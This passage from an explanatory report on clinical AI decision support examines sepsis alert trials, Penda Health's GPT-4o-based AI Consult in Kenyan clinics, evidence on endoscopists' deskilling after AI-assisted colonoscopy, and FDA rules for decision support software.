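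The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the rest. A plausible reason is that a doctor who believes a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, and might have ordered them just as soon without the alert.

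The patients probably differed as well. At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, or if the alert came in the evening or at night. Differences between patients could produce the study's death rates, 14.3 per cent for promptly confirmed patients and 17.6 per cent for the others, even if confirming an alert had no effect. This would happen if 12 per cent of patients with obvious sepsis died, compared with 22 per cent of those with a confusing illness, and if 77 per cent of the promptly confirmed patients and 44 per cent of the others had obvious sepsis.

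The researchers' adjustments should remove some of this difference, but only what the records capture. Nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond quickly or slowly. Every patient in the comparison also had an alert, so the study doesn't measure how many lives a hospital would save by installing TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says that a trial of TREWS "showed reduced sepsis mortality", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the company that licenses the system.

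### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

When MetroHealth in Cleveland still used Epic's first sepsis model, it randomized whether emergency department staff saw the model's alert for each patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, reports the results for 598 patients with sepsis. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when staff saw the alert and 3.0 hours when it was hidden. Patients whose alerts were shown also spent a median of 24.1 of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others.

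A model with a poor record at Michigan therefore seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. The alert went to a pharmacist as well as the doctor, so it did not depend on one busy person noticing it. Yasir Tarabichi, who worked on the trial, argued in an announcement from MetroHealth that studies of the score "in isolation" don't reflect how hospitals would use it. But the trial can't separate the score's effect from the pharmacist's. The results also cover only patients who had sepsis, so they leave out any harm from false alarms, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

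A trial in a Thai hospital found a smaller benefit from a machine-learning alert. The share of patients with sepsis who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent, but the median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

The largest trial used no machine learning. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues studied 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Their alert used qSOFA, a score that counts fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. If a patient had at least two of these, the software notified the nurse and the doctor, and the hospital expected them to acknowledge the alert. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the wards also trained staff to respond.

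Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when sepsis alerts were on. Every ward started without visible alerts, and the researchers chose at random when each would switch them on. This randomization makes the trial much better evidence that alerts can save lives than the TREWS comparison. However, wards got the alerts at different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the analysis had to separate the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. The trial also tested the score, the training and the expected response together.

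Other favourable results come from non-randomised comparisons. NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports 14 per cent lower hospital mortality among patients flagged by an alert in north-west London. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after a nurse-facing alert was introduced. Hospitals often improve sepsis care in several ways at once, so the alerts may explain only part of these differences.

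### Making an alert quick to check

The staff time needed to find one true case is the time per check divided by the PPV. If each check takes ten minutes and the PPV is 12 per cent, staff spend about 83 minutes per case. If the screen shows them what to look at and cuts each check to three minutes, they spend 25 minutes per case. To save as much time with ten-minute checks, the model's PPV would have to rise to 40 per cent.

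An explanation can therefore be useful without helping anyone understand the model. A nurse who sees a star beside a heart rate of 190 knows to check the electrode. qSOFA goes further, because it needs no separate explanation and a nurse can check all three items at the bedside. But the Saudi trial did not compare qSOFA with an opaque model, so nobody knows how much this transparency contributed.

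Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses about TREWS. The clinicians had little time to study which measurements mattered most, and some wrongly thought the model just checked whether values had crossed fixed limits. The clinicians did not believe that understanding the model's logic for a particular patient would change their decision. They trusted it because of experience, colleagues' recommendations and validation studies, and they checked its alerts by examining the patient. One emergency doctor said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." All worked at one hospital where the system was popular, so clinicians elsewhere may want more from an explanation.

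The developers had made this kind of check easier by delaying each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, which clinicians could confirm. But the delay reduced the early warning that hospitals wanted. The clinicians said that before acting on an alert for a patient without symptoms, they would want evidence from clinical trials or the experience of dismissing such an alert and later seeing the patient develop sepsis.

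## An AI safety check in Kenyan primary care

A language model can check the record of almost any visit, whereas a sepsis alert covers only one condition. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses such a model to check the work of its clinical officers. A clinical officer has a three-year diploma and diagnoses and treats patients independently, often with no senior colleague to ask.

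The tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual order of clinician review. The officer decides first, the software checks for mistakes, and the officer then chooses whether to change anything. The software achieves nothing if officers ignore good warnings, so under-reliance matters at least as much here as over-reliance.

### How AI Consult works

The first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months. Officers often skipped it when a case seemed familiar, so it could not warn them when they were confident but wrong.

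*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, which runs automatically. Whenever the officer finishes the section for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, usually within about three seconds. Green means no concern. Yellow displays a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged. Penda adjusted the thresholds repeatedly to avoid alert fatigue.

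Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### Fewer errors in the records

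Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which officers had used AI. The main results cover the visits from March onwards:

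| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent. Two physicians rating the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Since they did not know which group the record came from, their disagreements would tend to obscure a real difference rather than create a false one.

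A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the record. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from officers writing down more of what they were already doing.

The alerts had little effect at first. Officers with and without AI Consult left a red warning unresolved in a similar share of visits, 35 to 40 per cent. For officers without it, the software ran in the background and hid its warnings. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3 per cent lower with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, had colleagues coach the officers and told each officer how they ranked. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 per cent with AI and stayed at about 40 per cent without it.

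Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients had no follow-up data.

### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began a few days later. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

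The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which points towards fewer failures with AI.

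The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups had different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where AI officers saw more patients, the AI group will have more failures even if the software helps. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

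| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 48 of 3,000 (1.6%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is slightly higher with AI. The trial's adjusted analysis allowed for differences in underlying failure rates between clinics and between officers, which removes much of this distortion.

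Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a benefit. The raw rates differ by only eight failures and partly reflect which clinics the patients attended. The adjusted estimate is fairer, but its confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower odds of failure to 8 per cent higher. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 13 per cent of the time. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure is the estimated reduction in the adjusted odds of failure.

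The trial found no sign of serious harm from the AI. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without it died or went into hospital, and reviewers linked none of these events to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Better ratings, but few changes in specific decisions

The panel also rated 2,000 records. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 for completeness of the notes (1.24 to 2.27). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents these higher ratings as better decision-making.

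The trial's counts of specific decisions support that claim less strongly. Among patients with a fever, officers used antibiotics correctly for 42 per cent with AI and 46 per cent without it. The trial also found no clear improvement in the use of malaria drugs or in the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition, though some of these comparisons were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient after adjustment, while the AI cost 4 cents per patient.

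A Nigerian experiment suggests why ratings of records can be too favourable. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient and later judged both plans without being told which was which.

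The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and nearly always said the feedback had helped. But the doctors found errors in about 64 per cent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. For a selected group of 59 patients, senior physicians also judged the plans from written notes alone. They found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans, while the doctors who had examined those patients saw no significant improvement.

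The senior physicians may have been right, since they had more training and gave more weight to treating high blood pressure. But the doctors at the clinic knew things about the patients that the notes may have left out. All the Kenyan ratings were based on records, so they could also have missed such information.

### What officers did with the red alerts

The Kenyan panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. It rated 91.8 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A flow diagram by Agweyu and colleagues shows what the officers did with each kind of advice:

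| Panel's rating of the advice | Outputs | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 918 | 180 (19.6%) | 532 (58.0%) | 206 (22.4%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15.0%) | 25 (62.5%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| Unsafe to some degree | 42 | 9 (21.4%) | 16 (38.1%) | 17 (40.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) |

Officers rejected unsafe advice nearly twice as often as safe advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they still at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe outputs. Of the 11 that the panel rated most clearly unsafe, they followed three fully and two partly.

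At Penda, under-reliance on the AI was more common than accepting bad advice, the problem that experiments with planted errors highlight. Officers completely ignored 206 safe outputs, about eight times the number of unsafe outputs they followed fully or partly. This comparison doesn't account for the severity of harm, and one dangerous prescription could outweigh many missed improvements.

The panel judged the officers' responses justified in only 28.4 per cent of cases. It approved 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, but only 18 of the 232 decisions to ignore it. Most of the responses it considered unjustified were partial compliance, which it rejected in 487 of 573 cases. Some of those officers may have had good reasons they didn't record, such as a patient who could not pay for a second test. Officers acted at least partly on 77 per cent of the alerts, which is a high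 rate for decision support.

An earlier study had more worrying results. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which officers had clicked the button in the 2024 version. Officers changed nothing in 62 per cent of these visits. The researchers calculated that officers followed 22 per cent of the beneficial advice but 58 per cent of the harmful advice.

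Those two percentages cannot be compared fairly. The researchers checked the most serious cases of harmful advice and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already chosen. An officer could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice meant changing the plan. The figures therefore show that officers tended to keep their original plans, but are weak evidence that they preferred bad advice.

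### Why patients did not measurably benefit

Even if the decisions did improve, most patients at these clinics would have recovered anyway. About 60 per cent of those in the trial had a fever or an infection. In the 2025 quality-improvement study, the raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2 per cent of the trial's patients. Most errors of this kind must therefore make little difference within two weeks. For example, a cold goes away even if the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic.

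Some benefits would also appear too late to count. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he might have seemed well for more than 14 days. Better care can also look worse if judged by how many patients seek further help. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because patients who expected a drug and didn't get one were dissatisfied.

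Partial uptake would have reduced any effect further. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, and officers fully followed only a fifth of the reviewed red alerts. Many officers in the group without AI had probably used the software before, since the earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began. Korom and colleagues found that officers with AI Consult learned to avoid red alerts, and the share of visits that triggered one at the first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent. Any officers in the group without AI who kept those habits would have made the two groups more alike.

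Shortages of tests and drugs are a less convincing explanation at Penda, whose clinics have laboratories and pharmacies. The 2024 version sometimes recommended tests the clinics could not do or medicines they did not stock, which made officers trust it less, but the 2025 version had instructions about local guidelines and resources. Shortages would probably matter more in a poorly supplied public clinic.

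The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If *p*₁ is the failure rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of patients needed is roughly proportional to

[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Agweyu and colleagues aimed for 9,000 patients, which gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent, close to their adjusted estimate, would take about 42,000. For rarer outcomes such as hospital admission and death, they estimate a trial would need more than 100,000. In the Michigan Public report, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, put that number at about 139,000. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

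A trial could need fewer patients if it enrolled only those whose visits triggered a red alert, then showed or hid the alert at random. In the 2025 study, AI reduced diagnostic errors by 31.5 per cent in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, about twice the overall reduction. But hiding such alerts would be hard to justify. During that study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing an officer who did not have AI Consult. The software had raised several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer could not see them.

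## Colonoscopy: what AI assistance does to the reviewer's own skill

Clinicians can learn from software that checks their work, as Penda's officers apparently did when they began to trigger fewer red alerts. But relying on AI assistance regularly may also weaken their unaided ability, an effect called deskilling. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77 per cent of US physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about deskilling. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy.

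### How AI helps doctors find polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing it. Some polyps, or growths on the lining, are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* that each extra percentage point in this rate is associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer appearing after the examination.

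Endoscopists miss about a quarter of adenomas in a single examination. Some never come into view, and others appear on the screen but nobody recognises them. AI can help only with those on the screen. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one.

Most randomised trials show that AI assistance raises the detection rate. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 trials that found an increase of 8.1 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which the rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

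Results in ordinary practice vary more. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at 42 randomly selected sites that received AI, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 sites that did not. But a randomised trial among experienced endoscopists in German private practices found no significant gain, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026).

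The extra adenomas are mostly small, and nobody has yet shown that finding them prevents cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* also reports that endoscopists using AI removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps. Removing these polyps adds cost and worry without preventing cancer.

### Unassisted detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The date of the examination determined whether a patient's colonoscopy used AI, and the equipment switched the software on or off automatically. The researchers could therefore compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with unassisted ones from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, when staff were still getting used to the software.

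The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| | Before AI | After AI arrived, software off | After AI arrived, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio against "before" (95% interval) | 1 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.80 (0.63 to 1.02) |

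Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

If the effect is real, it also changes how to read the earlier trials. In the second period, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but detection with AI was still about three points lower than at the same centres before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may also have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with endoscopists whom AI had already made less watchful. The Veterans results are reassuring on this point because detection rose above the hospitals' own earlier rate.

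### Other explanations for the drop

Because the switching was automatic, endoscopists could not have saved the software for difficult patients. But the two periods were not randomised, and other things besides the software changed between them.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The total workload may not have grown, since the screening examinations had stopped, but the mix of patients probably changed. Detection fell both with the software on and with it off, as it would have if the new patients had fewer adenomas.

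The researchers adjusted for the patient's sex, age (60 or older) and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and the estimate barely changed. However, they did not know why 37 per cent of patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether the endoscopists had started to hurry.

The fall in detection rates was uneven. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, lost 12.1 points, though Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever happens in between. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent and so accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

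Endoscopists did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths either. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 afterwards, and six cancers before and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but the study does not show any.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change in habits is more plausible. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves told GI & Hepatology News that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on. They suspect that endoscopists wait for the box to appear instead of searching. An endoscopist who keeps that habit when working without AI will miss polyps they could still recognise, but could probably recover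 quickly.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work "hypothesis-generating" in their published reply to such letters and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the study is weak evidence that AI caused the fall, though it gives hospitals good reason to measure unassisted performance.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

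| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group clearly lost or gained skill. The apparent rise among inexperienced endoscopists largely disappears in the odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between individuals. That adjustment matters because those who found the most polyps did most of the examinations in the last phase.

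The result for experienced endoscopists is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it does not rule out a smaller or temporary one. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once endoscopists stop using the software. The Norwegian measure could also miss a decline limited to the smallest adenomas. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

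A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because its endoscopists alternated between rooms with and without AI for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in unassisted detection. However, the endoscopists could have improved through ordinary experience over that time, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

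Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point to a different problem in the Japanese data. In groups of equal size, endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI's boxes draw attention away from dangerous polyps to trivial ones. Okumura's group answers in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the groups probably differed in ways the matching did not capture. This explanation seems likelier, since a growth that large is hard to overlook.

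Henry and East's broader point is harder to dismiss. The detection rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that flags tiny adenomas already in view can raise the rate without making the inspection more careful. A hospital's detection rate could then rise with AI while its endoscopists got worse at searching on their own.

### How review could weaken after approval

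Deskilling would lower *w*, the probability in the joint-accuracy formula that the clinician is right when the AI is wrong. Trials measure *w* in clinicians who learned to work without the software. A hospital may use the same system for ten years with clinicians who rarely work without it.

Suppose a tool is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and reviewers catch 50 of its 100 errors when the hospital adopts it. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If *w* fell by the same proportion, reviewers would catch about 40. Overall accuracy would drop by only one percentage point, which few hospitals would notice, but 60 errors would reach patients instead of 50.

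The Polish study did not measure *w* itself. Its unassisted examinations included many polyps that the software would have marked, and a clinician might get worse at spotting those while still noticing the ones the software misses. To measure *w*, researchers would have to run the software in the background during unassisted examinations, before and after a period of regular AI use, and count the adenomas that only the endoscopist found.

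### Trainees who learn with AI

An experienced doctor who loses a skill may recover it with practice, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire it. An editorial that Calafiore describes warns that AI could be a crutch for trainees, hiding a deficiency until they have to work without the software.

AI helps trainees while they are using it. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials of trainees and less experienced endoscopists, covering 3,158 patients, and found that AI raised the detection rate by 6.9 percentage points (2.7 to 11.0). They caution that the result does not show that training with AI produces more competent independent endoscopists.

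Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. The researchers reviewed the first 1,000 examinations that each endoscopist then performed alone, without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others. They also spent longer on the inspection, about nine minutes instead of eight, although the records lacked this time for more than a third of patients.

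This is the opposite of what the crutch theory predicts. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught trainees to look closely at the bowel wall. But the six trainees were not randomly assigned, and they had different mentors. Detection rates among trainees elsewhere have ranged from 14 to 36 per cent, so even with 6,000 patients, a five-point gap between two groups of three trainees could easily come from who happened to be in each group.

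The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy asks clinicians to have basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI. Its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence.

### Skills that may safely lapse

Doctors have let skills lapse before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

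In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI. They describe "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists who can rely on the software to spot polyps spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to remove. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities staff need when the software is absent or wrong.

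That condition is hard to meet in colonoscopy. Even if the software never breaks down, somebody has to find what it misses. In the Veterans study, AI did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer. An endoscopist who stopped searching and waited for the software's boxes could miss more of these. Chehade's example also took many years to work out, and patients who had complications in the meantime still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way.

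### Scheduled practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues propose periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees. Mori and colleagues recommend monitoring detection rates before, during and after the introduction of AI, and say that hospitals might consider withdrawing it if performance suffers.

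None of them cites a trial of scheduled unaided practice. The Polish and Japanese studies come closest, because their endoscopists still did about half of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than any practice schedule is likely to provide. Detection did not fall in Japan. It did in Poland, and if AI was the cause, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

Practice without AI on real patients also means more missed adenomas. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points and a hospital switches it off for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies, about eight more of those 100 patients will go home with an undetected adenoma. Simulation would avoid these misses, but researchers would need to show that it preserves performance with real patients. A trial could randomly assign endoscopists to continuous AI or to AI with scheduled breaks, then compare how the two groups perform with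 the software off.

Most hospitals could track a department's unaided skill, but tracking one doctor's would take too long. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and as many from afterwards. The 19 Polish endoscopists together performed 795 before and 648 after.

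## What regulators and jurors expect of the reviewing clinician

US and European rules rely on clinicians to notice when software is wrong. But regulators don't ask hospitals to measure how well a particular clinician would work without AI, and few hospitals can. If a clinician misses a software error and the patient sues, a US jury may have to decide whether the clinician should have followed the software.

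### The US exemption for software that clinicians can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, so a developer may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from these rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance, published on 6 January and reissued with minor corrections on 29 January, isn't legally binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

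Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
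4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

FDA does not have to check an exempt product's accuracy before doctors use it because, under the fourth criterion, each doctor is supposed to be able to check each recommendation.

### What developers should disclose

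FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating what the product is for, which professionals should use it, and on which patients. Developers should also list the data the product needs and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. That explanation should cover the general method, the patients whose data they used, and the results of validation studies, including any groups for whom accuracy is unknown or varies widely. With each recommendation, the software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data.

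One of FDA's examples shows how much a developer may have to disclose to avoid device regulation. A program uses a woman's medical record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, to suggest follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider its suggestions. FDA would still regulate the program as a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed which facts the program uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

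However, the guidance doesn't require developers to measure *w*, the probability that the clinician is right when the AI is wrong, or otherwise show that clinicians catch errors. Developers have to supply information that might raise *w*, but the guidance says only that some may need usability tests to find out whether their design allows independent review.

Clinicians who have the means to review advice can still miss its errors. The physicians in Qazi's trial had AI training, conventional reference sources and more than 12 minutes per case, but errors planted in ChatGPT's advice still lowered their scores. The guidance also sets no test of faithfulness. It gives software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results as one example of what could escape enforcement, and a language model can do this. The model's written reasoning could appear to explain its recommendation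 while leaving out what determined it.

### Single recommendations

The FDA still considers software to fail the third criterion if it gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. But under a policy new in 2026, it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use.

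Letting software show a single option when only one is appropriate is a reasonable change, since adding poor options to a list does not make the best one easier to check. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came at the top of a list of five than when it came alone. But the developer has to decide in advance when only one option is appropriate, and if the developer is wrong, the doctor gets no hint that there was an alternative.

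### One risk score over two periods

FDA treats software differently when its predictions are urgent. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar for developers, Faruq and Deoras (2026) compare two programs that predict a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. The program that predicts the risk of future events qualifies for the new tolerance of single outputs, but the one that predicts risk over the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion and remains a device.

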